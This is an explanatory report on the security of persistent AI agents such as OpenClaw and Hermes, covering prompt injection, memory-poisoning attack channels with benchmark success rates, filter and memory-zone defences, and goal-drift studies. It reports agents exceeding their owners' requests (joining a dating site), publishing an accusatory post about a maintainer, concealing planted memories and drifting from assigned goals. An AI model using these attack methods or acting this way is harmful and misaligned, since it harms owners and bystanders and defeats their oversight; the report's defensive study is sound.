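The agent used access that Luo had given it and interpreted his broad request more broadly than he had intended. Nobody broke into his computer, and the reports mention no hidden instruction from an outsider. A human assistant told to "try out some platforms" would probably have asked before joining a dating site. The known harm is small, but it is documented, unlike any harm from most of the exposed keys.

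Narrower credentials might not have prevented it. Many websites need only an email address to open an account, so an agent that can read its owner's confirmation emails can often register in the owner's name. It may also be able to reset the passwords of existing accounts.

Persistence played a limited part, because a one-session agent with a browser could have made the profile in a few minutes. It would then have stopped, though, while Luo's agent was still working on the matches when he found out.

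An AFP analysis of prominent MoltMatch profiles also found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. A person may have chosen the photographs, so the profile is poor evidence of how agents behave.

A few days before the reports about Luo, an agent apparently used its accounts to attack a software maintainer who had rejected its proposal. Willison describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which seemed to belong to an OpenClaw agent, offered a performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him by name of gatekeeping and prejudice.

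The accounts worked as intended here too, and the agent was presumably allowed to write to both. The problem was what it published. The owner may have told it to answer critics this way, so the case doesn't show that an agent will do this unprompted. Either way, a check on the agent's credentials would have found nothing wrong.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew a similar distinction in an interview with Fortune (2026). He said developers can fix particular vulnerabilities but can't easily solve the problem of an agent that acts on its own, because that is also what makes it attractive. An update fixed CVE-2026-25253, but no update could have guaranteed that Luo's agent would understand what he meant.

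### The maintainers' trust boundary

OpenClaw's maintainers support one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one person or a team whose members trust each other. They write that "everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's delegated tool authority." People who don't trust each other therefore need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. The maintainers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then what it can reach, and to rely on the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate it.

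OpenClaw's maintainers close a security report without action if it shows only that hidden text misled the model and no other control failed, because they have no general patch for prompt injection. This policy affects the project's statistics. OpenClaw counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It had closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical.

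Many of the closed reports were surely worthless. Steinberger's examples include the complaint that someone who already has the token can do bad things. But under its rules, the project could also close a report of the stranger's email and the translator's invoice. The 535 published reports don't measure harm either, because a published flaw may never have hurt anyone.

Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complained that the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad command-line access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical for ordinary users. His point about guardrails is fair, but the rest is less convincing because OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, according to its documentation, and its sandbox was still off by default in version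 2.0.

A later change relied on the same idea of trust. OpenClaw's maintainers warn in *v2026.9.2*, the release notes for a September version, that agents on a shared gateway can now read and search each other's conversations unless the owner restricts this. This may be useful to a single owner with three agents, but if two flatmates share a gateway, one's agent might be able to read a password the other pasted into a chat.

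### Responses and their limits

The Chinese government restricted OpenClaw in state bodies and banks in March 2026. Officials cited security concerns, including the risk that agents might delete or leak data, and also mentioned energy use. Banning OpenClaw from office computers is simple to understand and avoids arguments about settings. But it doesn't protect private owners, and it can't easily stop an employee from giving an agent at home access to a work account.

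Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw, with its own staff.

According to TechSpot, OpenClaw 2.0 introduced masked entry for credentials, to keep them out of the chat history and the model's context, and can fetch them from the password manager 1Password. It also added a secret store, but The Register's review noted that the store doesn't encrypt passwords and API keys on disk, and that the sandbox is off by default. The reviewer concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

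The missing sandbox is probably the more serious of these two problems, because a sandbox would limit the damage done by an agent that a stranger has misled. Encryption at rest would do little in that case, since the gateway has to decrypt a key to use it. It does protect keys on a stolen laptop or a misplaced backup, but an owner can get some of that protection by encrypting the whole disk.

Other products isolate their agents by design. NanoClaw, one of the smaller rewrites, runs its agents in containers, so a malicious skill can't simply read the owner's other files. VentureBeat described it as having a smaller attack surface than OpenClaw 2.0 and suggested it might suit organisations that want a narrower boundary.

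NVIDIA's NemoClaw goes further and keeps the key used to pay for NVIDIA's models away from the agent (NVIDIA, 2026). The owner enters the key during setup, and NemoClaw saves it in a file outside the agent's environment. To call the model, the agent sends a request without the key to a local gateway. The gateway adds the key, forwards the request to NVIDIA and returns the answer without the key. Because the agent never has the key, a hostile web page can't get the agent to reveal it.

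A malicious instruction might still get the agent to use a credential it can't see. An agent that can request a thousand model calls through a gateway can run up a bill without seeing the key, and it could misuse a mailbox connected in the same way. If the translator's agent ran in a container and a gateway added the Gmail token to each request, the stranger's email could still lead the agent to find the invoice and send it. The translator would do better to let the agent write drafts but send them personally, though some replies would then wait until morning.

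## How false entries get into an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its behaviour in later sessions. For example, a stranger's email might get the translator's agent to save a note that the Berlin client's invoices now go to a new address. The agent may then send every later invoice there, whereas an email that only tricks it into sending out one invoice does its damage once.

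An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, so the attacker has to get it in front of the model again in each new session. With memory poisoning, one successful write may be enough, because the harness then loads the text into later prompts from a file that usually records what the owner wants. If the text came from an email, deleting the email doesn't remove it from memory. The run that reads the email can also look harmless. For example, an agent that only reads mail and saves notes at 8:00 can leave a false note for a run at 14:00 that has a payment tool.

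An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each hostile email had a 5% chance of leaving a false entry, and the chances were independent, 20 emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A one-session agent might also fall for one email in 20, but the effect would end with the session. The harm from memory poisoning therefore depends on persistence in a way that the harm from Yue's deleted emails and the malicious skills on ClawHub did not.

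Agents don't always act on what they have stored. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ZoneClaw* with a harmless sentence that the model had no reason to refuse. They gave OpenClaw, running GPT-5.5, 30 office tasks and put a sentence in its memory saying that suitable documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions. The review appeared in 14 of the 30 results. It appeared in none when the user's request overruled the sentence, and in four when another line in memory limited unrequested additions. An owner can therefore overrule a stored sentence, but only by knowing about it or by having already forbidden that kind of behavior.

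### Four ways to write to memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which entries are added to an agent's memory and six types of attack that use them. They assume the attacker is an outsider who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. The attacker can't open the memory files, change the agent's standing instructions or write to the agent as its owner, and doesn't know which model it uses.

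The simplest way to get a false entry into an agent's memory is to tell the agent to save it. Agents save what their owners ask them to remember, but through prompt injection they may also obey a command in a stranger's email. In a delayed version of this attack, text hidden in a document tells the agent to save an entry once the owner says yes to something. The agent summarises the document and asks an ordinary question, the owner agrees, and the agent saves the entry as if the owner had consented to it.

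Some agents have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies. An attacker does not need to command such an agent to save a false statement, and can instead present it as useful knowledge, such as a change in a company's procedures. An attacker can also imitate the agent's own record of a successful job. If one step in the invented job serves the attacker, the agent may repeat that step the next time it has a similar job.

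False entries can also get in through compaction, because part of the summary may be saved to memory. The model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a false claim several times in different words. The attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window. The resulting summary may also leave out a safety instruction that the owner gave only once.

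The last channel is the creation of skills from completed tasks, which Hermes does by itself. If an outsider's text led Hermes to take a hostile step during a task, that step can become part of the stored skill, so an attacker doesn't need to publish a malicious skill on a marketplace. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. According to Dash and colleagues, it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so later revisions may build on the hostile step instead of removing it.

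All four channels lack a check between the model's decision to save something and the saved file. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the policy when it refused a harmless request. They report no success rate, but the demonstration shows that an attacker can use memory to make an agent refuse harmless requests as well as to make it dangerous.

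### How often two agents stored and used planted text

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, with 600 for each of five attack types and 240 for the attack on skills. Each case begins with a normal task, such as reading a file or sorting out a calendar, and the material for the task contains hostile text. After the session, a language model acting as judge checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's answer or action reflects the false entry.

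The researchers ran OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings and the same model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. On average across the attack types, OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. The stored entries influenced a later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes.

An attack has to pass both stages to work. The influence rates cover only successful writes, so multiplying the write rate by the influence rate for each attack type gives its overall success rate.

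| Attack type | OpenClaw: stored | Then influenced a later session | Both | Hermes: stored | Then influenced a later session | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
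| False statement presented as knowledge | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past job | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Hostile step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

About 5% of the attacks worked from start to finish on OpenClaw, compared with about 43% on Hermes. The Hermes figure rises to 44.0% without the skill attack, which Dash and colleagues could not apply to OpenClaw.

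A high write rate alone can overstate how well an attack works. OpenClaw stored about two-thirds of the commands that waited for a "yes", but most of those had no effect later. It stored far fewer of the plain commands to remember something, but those it stored had an effect nearly half the time. The attack stored most often was only slightly more successful overall.

Dash and colleagues explain the gap between the agents by how freely each one writes and reads its memory. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters, a threshold a hostile document can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is present whether or not it is relevant to the task. OpenClaw saves less, and according to the paper, its model sees a stored entry only if it calls a search tool.

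That last point is doubtful for MEMORY.md. The harness normally loads this file automatically, as Ma and colleagues also report, so the agent would usually see a false line in it. The point could still explain the results if most of the planted entries went into the daily notes.

The simulation differs from real use in ways that could make attacks either less or more likely to succeed. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text in the prompt and told the agent to treat it as untrusted outside data. A real agent fetches such text with a tool and may get no warning, so it could be easier to fool. But the later question was always about the subject of the false entry, which a real owner might not raise for months. The researchers also tested only one model. The figures of 5% and 43% are therefore useful for comparing the two designs under the same conditions, but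 they don't give the chance that a particular email will succeed.

### What an attacker needs

AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory published by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues in 2024, required an attacker who could write directly to the agent's memory or to the collection of documents it searches. In 2025 Shen Dong and colleagues showed that an attacker could add entries to memory by sending the agent ordinary queries, without direct access to the database. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* points out that the attacker still had to be a user of the agent. The attack therefore works better against an assistant shared by many employees at a company than against one on someone's own laptop.

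The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks on the memory of two consumer products, first ChatGPT and later Google's Gemini. The Gemini attack, from February 2025, combined prompt injection with what he called delayed tool invocation, in which hidden text sets up an action for later in the conversation, as a command that waits for a "yes" does. His demonstrations showed that memory attacks could work on widely used products, but not how often they would succeed.

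The July 2026 study *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* limited the attacker to a single email. The researchers ran a real mail server and put the hostile email among ordinary ones in each inbox. A small language model trained for the purpose wrote the hostile emails. An attack succeeded only if the email got a false memory into storage, the agent's reply gave no sign of it, and the memory changed the agent's answer in a separate session later.

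With GPT-5.4 and an inbox check that ran in the background, the whole attack succeeded in 87.5% of the 56 test cases on OpenClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. This almost eliminated the large gap between the two agents in the earlier benchmark, so the quality of the attack and the choice of model may matter more than how cautiously a harness saves and retrieves its notes. With Mem0's searchable store in place of the built-in files, the attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both agents.

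Clumsy attacks did much worse. The simplest emails, which openly asked the agent to save something without mentioning it, never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they got a false memory into storage in 87.5% of background runs with Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model. The better models had apparently learned in training to recognise obvious tricks, but not to distrust a well-written email. Sonnet 4.6 resisted more often than GPT-5.4, although the trained attacker still succeeded in 71.4% of background runs on an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's tools.

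Background runs also made the attack easier to hide. When the owner asked OpenClaw to check the mail, GPT-5.4's reply concealed the attempt in 82.1% of cases, compared with 100% when a timer started the run. When the user asked for the check, MiniMax-M2.5 stored 98.2% of the false memories but concealed only 21.4% of the attempts, because it wrote out its reasoning in the chat. This gave the owner some accidental protection. Models that report only the result are more pleasant to use but give the owner fewer clues about an attack.

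These success rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They started with 200 false memories, put each one directly into OpenClaw's storage and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. The 87.5% applies to false memories that were already known to work once stored. If the other 92 would all have failed, the rate over the full 200 would be about 47%, which is still far above 5%. An attacker could also run the same check on a private copy of OpenClaw before sending anything.

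The models sometimes stored a false entry but didn't use it in later answers. This happened most often with entries meant to weaken the user's computer security, perhaps because the advice looked dangerous in any context. The models were more likely to use stored false entries about health or money.

### Evidence from real use

In February 2026 Microsoft's Defender research team published a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", its term for manipulating an AI system's memory for profit. A company that gets an assistant to remember it as a trusted supplier may appear in the assistant's recommendations for months, and the user has no reason to suspect them.

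Dash and colleagues cite this Microsoft report as a real-world incident, along with Rehberger's attack on Gemini and a 2025 report by Palo Alto Networks about Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The last two are better described as researchers' demonstrations. The Microsoft report is more relevant to ordinary users because it concerns people with something to gain, but the paper gives no figures for people affected or losses in any of the three cases.

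Measuring the harm would require finding users whose assistants had stored a false entry and comparing the advice they received with what they would have received without it. None of the experiments described here involved real users. There is good evidence that memory poisoning can work and some evidence that people outside laboratories are interested in it, but there is no reliable figure for how often it has hurt anyone.

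### Filtering what the agent reads

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection filters on memory attacks. They also ran the filters on harmless text, since a filter that blocks everything would catch every attack. They then retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning and tested them again.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught after adaptation | Harmless texts flagged after adaptation |
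|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 61.60% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | Not tested | Not tested |

PromptArmor did best, but it missed nearly a third of the attacks. Out of 100 harmless emails, it would wrongly flag about one, while DataFilter would flag about 53, making the agent almost useless for email. PromptArmor's drawback is that it has to run everything through a 70-billion-parameter model before the agent reads it. That model is more than 100 times the size of PIGuard's.

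Dash and colleagues conclude that adapting the filters did not meaningfully improve them. This slightly understates the improvement in CommandSans, which caught more attacks and raised far fewer false alarms after adaptation. But none of the adapted filters caught more than 62% of attacks.

Attacks that contain no command are harder to filter. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the attacks with visible signs, such as a command to remember, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. A filter can learn to recognise an order to save something, but an email's wording doesn't show whether a client really has a new address for invoices.

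Other defences also had trouble with the trained attacker in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the attacker's emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases. AgentDoG, which looks at the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of the email alone, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the agent built with Anthropic's tools. These attacks are hard to detect from an agent's actions because a good assistant also saves notes after reading ordinary emails.

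### Labels and memory zones

If false entries can't be recognised by their wording, the harness could still record where each entry came from. Dash and colleagues recommend such provenance labels but didn't test them on stored entries. In their benchmark, agents saved hostile text even when the prompt had labelled it as untrusted. A label therefore needs a rule about what the agent may do with the labelled text. OpenClaw, for example, keeps an untrusted MEMORY.md out of the prompt, but this also excludes any true and useful entries in the file.

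ZoneClaw, the system that Ma and colleagues built on OpenClaw, lets an agent keep outside claims without acting on them. It divides the memory into an owner's policy that no agent can edit, a trusted zone that guides the agent's work, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside. It also divides the agent into four roles with different access:

- The observer reads outside material and can write only to the untrusted zone.
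- The gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and the trusted zone, and is the only role that can move one into the trusted zone.
- The planner works out the steps of a task from the policy and the trusted zone.
- The executor carries out the steps and doesn't see the untrusted zone.

Suppose an attacker sends the translator's agent an email saying that every outgoing message must also go to an archive address. The observer records the claim and its source. The gatekeeper finds no support for the claim in the policy or the trusted zone, so it keeps the claim out of the trusted zone. When the translator later asks the agent to send a client an update, the executor writes the email without having received the claim, so no copy goes to the attacker.

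Ma and colleagues tested this kind of attack and three others: a rule to copy chat posts to an extra channel, a false notice that a documentation site had moved, and a false source for buying a product. They ran each attack 15 times on each of four models in two settings, one started by the user and one by a schedule, for a total of 480 trials. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 372 trials. With the ZoneClaw defence, they succeeded in six, and the agents finished the legitimate task in 458.

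The same team compared ZoneClaw with four existing defences, which it adapted to this setting. Watcher uses a separate monitor to review each proposed memory entry. In PrivSep, one agent reads outside material and passes a structured summary to a second agent, which acts. ClawGuard checks tool calls against limits derived from the task, and MELON blocks calls that the model would make even without seeing the user's request. The attack results in the table are from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ordinary-task scores come from 30 office tasks with GPT-5.5 and no attacker, and the costs come from 15 runs of the email attack with Qwen3.7-Plus.

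| Defence | Successful attacks | Score on ordinary tasks | API cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 of 120 | 50.6% | $0.0185 | 78 seconds |
| Watcher | 82 of 120 | 51.0% | $0.0504 | 140 seconds |
| PrivSep | 60 of 120 | 39.2% | $0.0367 | 134 seconds |
| ClawGuard | 72 of 120 | 48.6% | $0.0368 | 118 seconds |
| MELON | 97 of 120 | 46.9% | $0.0715 | 132 seconds |
| ZoneClaw | 0 of 120 | 47.0% | $0.0322 | 177 seconds |

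ZoneClaw more than doubled the running time, because the four roles mostly wait for one another, and raised the API cost by about three-quarters. The agent's score on ordinary tasks was 3.6 points lower with ZoneClaw than with no defence, but 30 tasks are too few to tell whether the difference is real. In one failed trial, the user had authorised a chat post, but the authorisation did not get from the planner to the executor, which declined to post. Owners would probably find such a mistake more annoying than a slow answer.

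The other defences did well only where the attack looked unusual. With Sonnet, ClawGuard stopped every email copy to an outside address, but only two of the 30 attacks that posted to an extra chat channel, which looked like a normal part of the workplace. The agent also completed the legitimate email less often with ClawGuard, in 20 of 30 trials compared with 29 of 30 without a defence.

Another experiment comes close to testing labels alone. Ma and colleagues kept the record of each claim's source but skipped the gatekeeper's decision and copied every claim into the trusted zone. Overall, more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Those on email and chat worked in 15 of 30 trials and those with false sources in 19 of 30, both down from 25 without a defence. Task completion on email and chat fell from 30 to 20. The test is a little unfair to labels, because copying a claim into the trusted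 zone makes it look as if somebody has checked it.

The gatekeeper's comparison of claims with trusted memory also seems to matter. When the gatekeeper judged each claim without that comparison, it let the attacker's claim into the trusted zone in 46 of 60 trials. Only five attacks succeeded, because the executor refused to act on most of these claims, but the zones were mainly meant to keep such claims out of trusted memory.

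ZoneClaw's results are impressive, but they come from a prototype tested by its own designers. They also tried two attacks that someone who knew how it worked might use. One supplied fake evidence that the owner's organisation had approved the new rule, and the other split the rule between two emails. Neither succeeded in 15 trials, but with so few trials the true success rate for each could be as high as about 20%. All six successful attacks in the main test used the false documentation notice and the Qwen model, so the choice of model still makes some difference.

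A false fact might be harder for the gatekeeper to catch than a false rule. In a separate test, it accepted three ordinary new facts from email, including a travel code and a project name, in all 30 trials and never accepted the rule about copying emails, as an owner would want. A new client's address is also an ordinary new fact, and if the trusted zone holds nothing about that client, the gatekeeper has nothing to check a false address against. The experiments don't show what it would do in that case.

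### Review by the owner

The owner can often check information that the agent can't. If the translator's agent asked before saving a new address for invoices, the translator could phone the client to confirm it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument for readable memory relies on this sort of correction, which is possible only if the owner reads what the agent has saved or is about to save.

To simulate an owner who does ask, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* added one sentence to the user's message requesting that the agent say what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the rate at which the reply hid the attempt fell from 82.1% to 7.1%, and the success rate of the full attack fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. On Hermes, it fell from 51.8% to 3.6%. The request was less effective with Anthropic's models, where the full attack still succeeded in 23.2% of cases with Sonnet 4.6 and 19.6%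 with Sonnet 4.5.

The request usually exposed the false entry but didn't prevent it. OpenClaw still stored it in 67.9% of cases and Hermes in 87.5%, so the owner would have had to read the reply, recognise the mistake and delete the entry. The replies were judged by a language model that had been told what to look for. An owner may well see nothing wrong with an accurate reply such as "I've noted the Berlin client's new invoicing address". The request also helps only when the owner is there to read the reply, which is not the case for most of an agent's overnight work.

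None of these studies measured how much work it takes to review an agent's memory. If an agent proposed 20 entries a day and each took 15 seconds to check, the owner would spend five minutes a day, plus the time to verify anything doubtful. Delay may be a bigger problem, because the agent couldn't use a new entry until the owner approved it. Owners may also stop reading these requests, as with other approvals. It would be more practical to ask only about entries that come from outside and change where the agent sends money, files or messages. The harness would need reliable provenance labels to identify those entries, and the translator would still have to verify the change by phone.

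## Whether agents' behaviour drifts over long runs

An agent's behaviour can also change over months of work without an attacker. Suppose the translator asks the agent to answer enquiries from new clients and never to offer a discount above 10%. Eight weeks later, it offers somebody 25%. It may have lost track of the task, for instance because compaction removed the limit from the prompt. It may have drifted from its goal because the limit, though still in the prompt, has less effect after dozens of exchanges with people who wanted a lower price. Or it may have acquired a new goal through memory, by saving a note that big discounts bring clients back and reading that note in every later session.

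Researchers call all of these "drift". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes goal drift to biases that build up in an agent's memory, but the main experiments on goal drift used agents with no stored memory. The translator could separate the causes by running a few trials, each with an enquiry from a client who wants a large discount.

| Cause | The translator repeats the limit in the same conversation | New session with the limit in the prompt and the same memory | New session with the limit in the prompt and an empty memory |
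|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lost track of the limit | The large discounts stop | They stop | They stop |
| The agent drifted during a long conversation | They may continue | They stop | They stop |
| A stored note gave the agent a new goal | They may continue | They may continue | They stop |

Real cases are harder to interpret. OpenClaw's heartbeats run in the main conversation by default, so that conversation can last for months. Each compaction summary may preserve a change in the agent's behaviour that began in the messages it replaced.

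An owner who suspects that a particular note is affecting an agent's behaviour can delete only that note and see what changes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes such a test on agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned. Most had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. The test concerned a skill, but it would work equally well for a note that may have changed an agent's goal.

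### Goal drift within one conversation

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Its instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented a quarter, in which the agent saw new prices and bought or sold stocks. One group of stocks was good for reducing emissions and the other for profit, so the agent couldn't serve both goals at once. It then received simulated emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change.

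The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. The drift score is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure (*φ*_b) minus the share with it (*φ*_e), or zero if the result is negative. An agent that put 80% of the budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the researchers simply stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added a reminder that the stated goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the other. An owner could put a similar reminder in a file that the harness loads into every prompt.

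In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily to serve its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still performed almost perfectly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The models failed more often by keeping polluting stocks they already held than by buying new ones.

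Arike and colleagues also asked the agents at the end what their goal was. In the hardest setting, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Naming the wrong goal is drift in the strict sense, but an agent that leaves some old stocks unsold and still names the right goal may just be doing the job badly.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so the length of the conversation alone didn't explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' earlier replies with random nonsense, and the agents did worse the more nonsense they saw. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. The nonsense test is also an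 odd measure of goals, because an agent that copies nonsense can't buy stocks and gets the worst possible score.

All of this happened within a single conversation, with no memory from earlier sessions. This kind of goal drift therefore doesn't depend on stored memory, though a harness that keeps one conversation going for months gives it more time to develop.

Newer models drift much less in the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

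The researchers then gave each newer model a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it take over for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions made clear that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. Some apparent drift may therefore come from unclear instructions.

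A persistent agent could easily end up in this position if its owner runs heartbeats on a cheap model in the same conversation that a stronger model uses for other work, or switches to a newer model and keeps the old conversation. Menon and colleagues didn't test OpenClaw, but their results are a good reason to start a new session after changing models.

Changing the instructions may not be enough either. In another test, the researchers edited the instructions after 15 quarters to replace the profit goal with the emissions goal, but didn't announce the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. An owner who edits a rule in a file might therefore see no effect until the next session.

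A drift score doesn't show whether the change is harmful. In Menon and colleagues' second simulation, set in an emergency room, the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, and giving priority to the sickest counted as drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes programming agents that had to add features while obeying a constraint in their instructions. They broke some constraints much more readily than others, depending on how well the constraint fitted the model's own values, how much outside pressure there was and how much context had accumulated. An apparently gradual change may therefore partly reflect a preference the model had from the start.

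### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. These jobs are simple, but the agents often performed worse as the runs went on. They misread delivery dates, forgot orders and sometimes got stuck on something irrelevant. One agent believed it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

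In most of these cases, the agent lost track of its task. The agent that wrote to the FBI had a false belief about its business, and its complaint would have made some sense if the belief had been true. The agents also had storage for notes, and the failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up. More memory might not have helped, since an agent can just as easily save a wrong delivery date.

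Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and an Arena version has several agents compete. Both score agents mainly by how much money they end up with. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark covering several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded. A newer model might end with a higher balance because it remembers orders better, bargains better or is more willing to cheat its suppliers.

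In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. A Claude model ran the shop for about a month, keeping notes because the full history wouldn't fit in its context window. It sold some goods at a loss and let staff talk it into discounts. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer and a red tie. In a follow-up that Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped losing money.

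A model that tends to please customers can give a discount in its first conversation, so a long run isn't needed to explain the discounts. The agent's claim to be human is more likely to be an effect of the long run, but Anthropic couldn't say what caused it. The claim also stopped within about a day, so it seems more like temporary confusion than a new goal.

### The same agent with and without memory

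It is easier to judge whether memory changes an agent's behaviour when the same model does the same tasks with and without it. Otherwise, readers may blame memory for mistakes that have another cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, dating from the months before the American energy company collapsed. The agent's mistakes, such as revealing confidential information, piled up over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

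In the main experiment, the researchers stopped after every 200 interactions, froze a copy of the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests. They also gave those requests to the same model without memory. They attributed a mistake to memory only if the model made it with memory but not without, and used something from the memory when making the mistake.

In one such mistake, the memory held two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a different employee £25,000. The memory system summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

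The error rate generally rose as the memory grew. On two simulated jobs, in a medical practice and a university registrar's office, memory systems that searched widely through a long history reached error rates of about 30% to 50%. A system that kept only recent messages stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. These rates are far too high as estimates for ordinary work, because the requests were chosen for having caused trouble in a trial run. Error rates on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose as the memory grew. The upward trend remained when the researchers shuffled the history, which suggests that the amount of stored material mattered more than the order of events.

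Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw. In each of 20 programming tasks, the agent had earlier saved a note describing a routine that could expose a password or key. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless memories about other work. More memories led to more exposed credentials in all seven combinations of model and program, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% (two of the 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw.

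This is the closest thing to a test of long use on OpenClaw, but the risky note was present throughout, so it measures the effect of the other memories around the note. The researchers suggest that the extra text drew the model's attention away from safety and made talk of credentials seem routine. If so, a one-session agent with the same 20,000 tokens in its prompt would probably make the same mistake. Persistence matters here because it explains how the text got into the prompt. The agents became more careless with private information, but that isn't evidence that they developed new goals.

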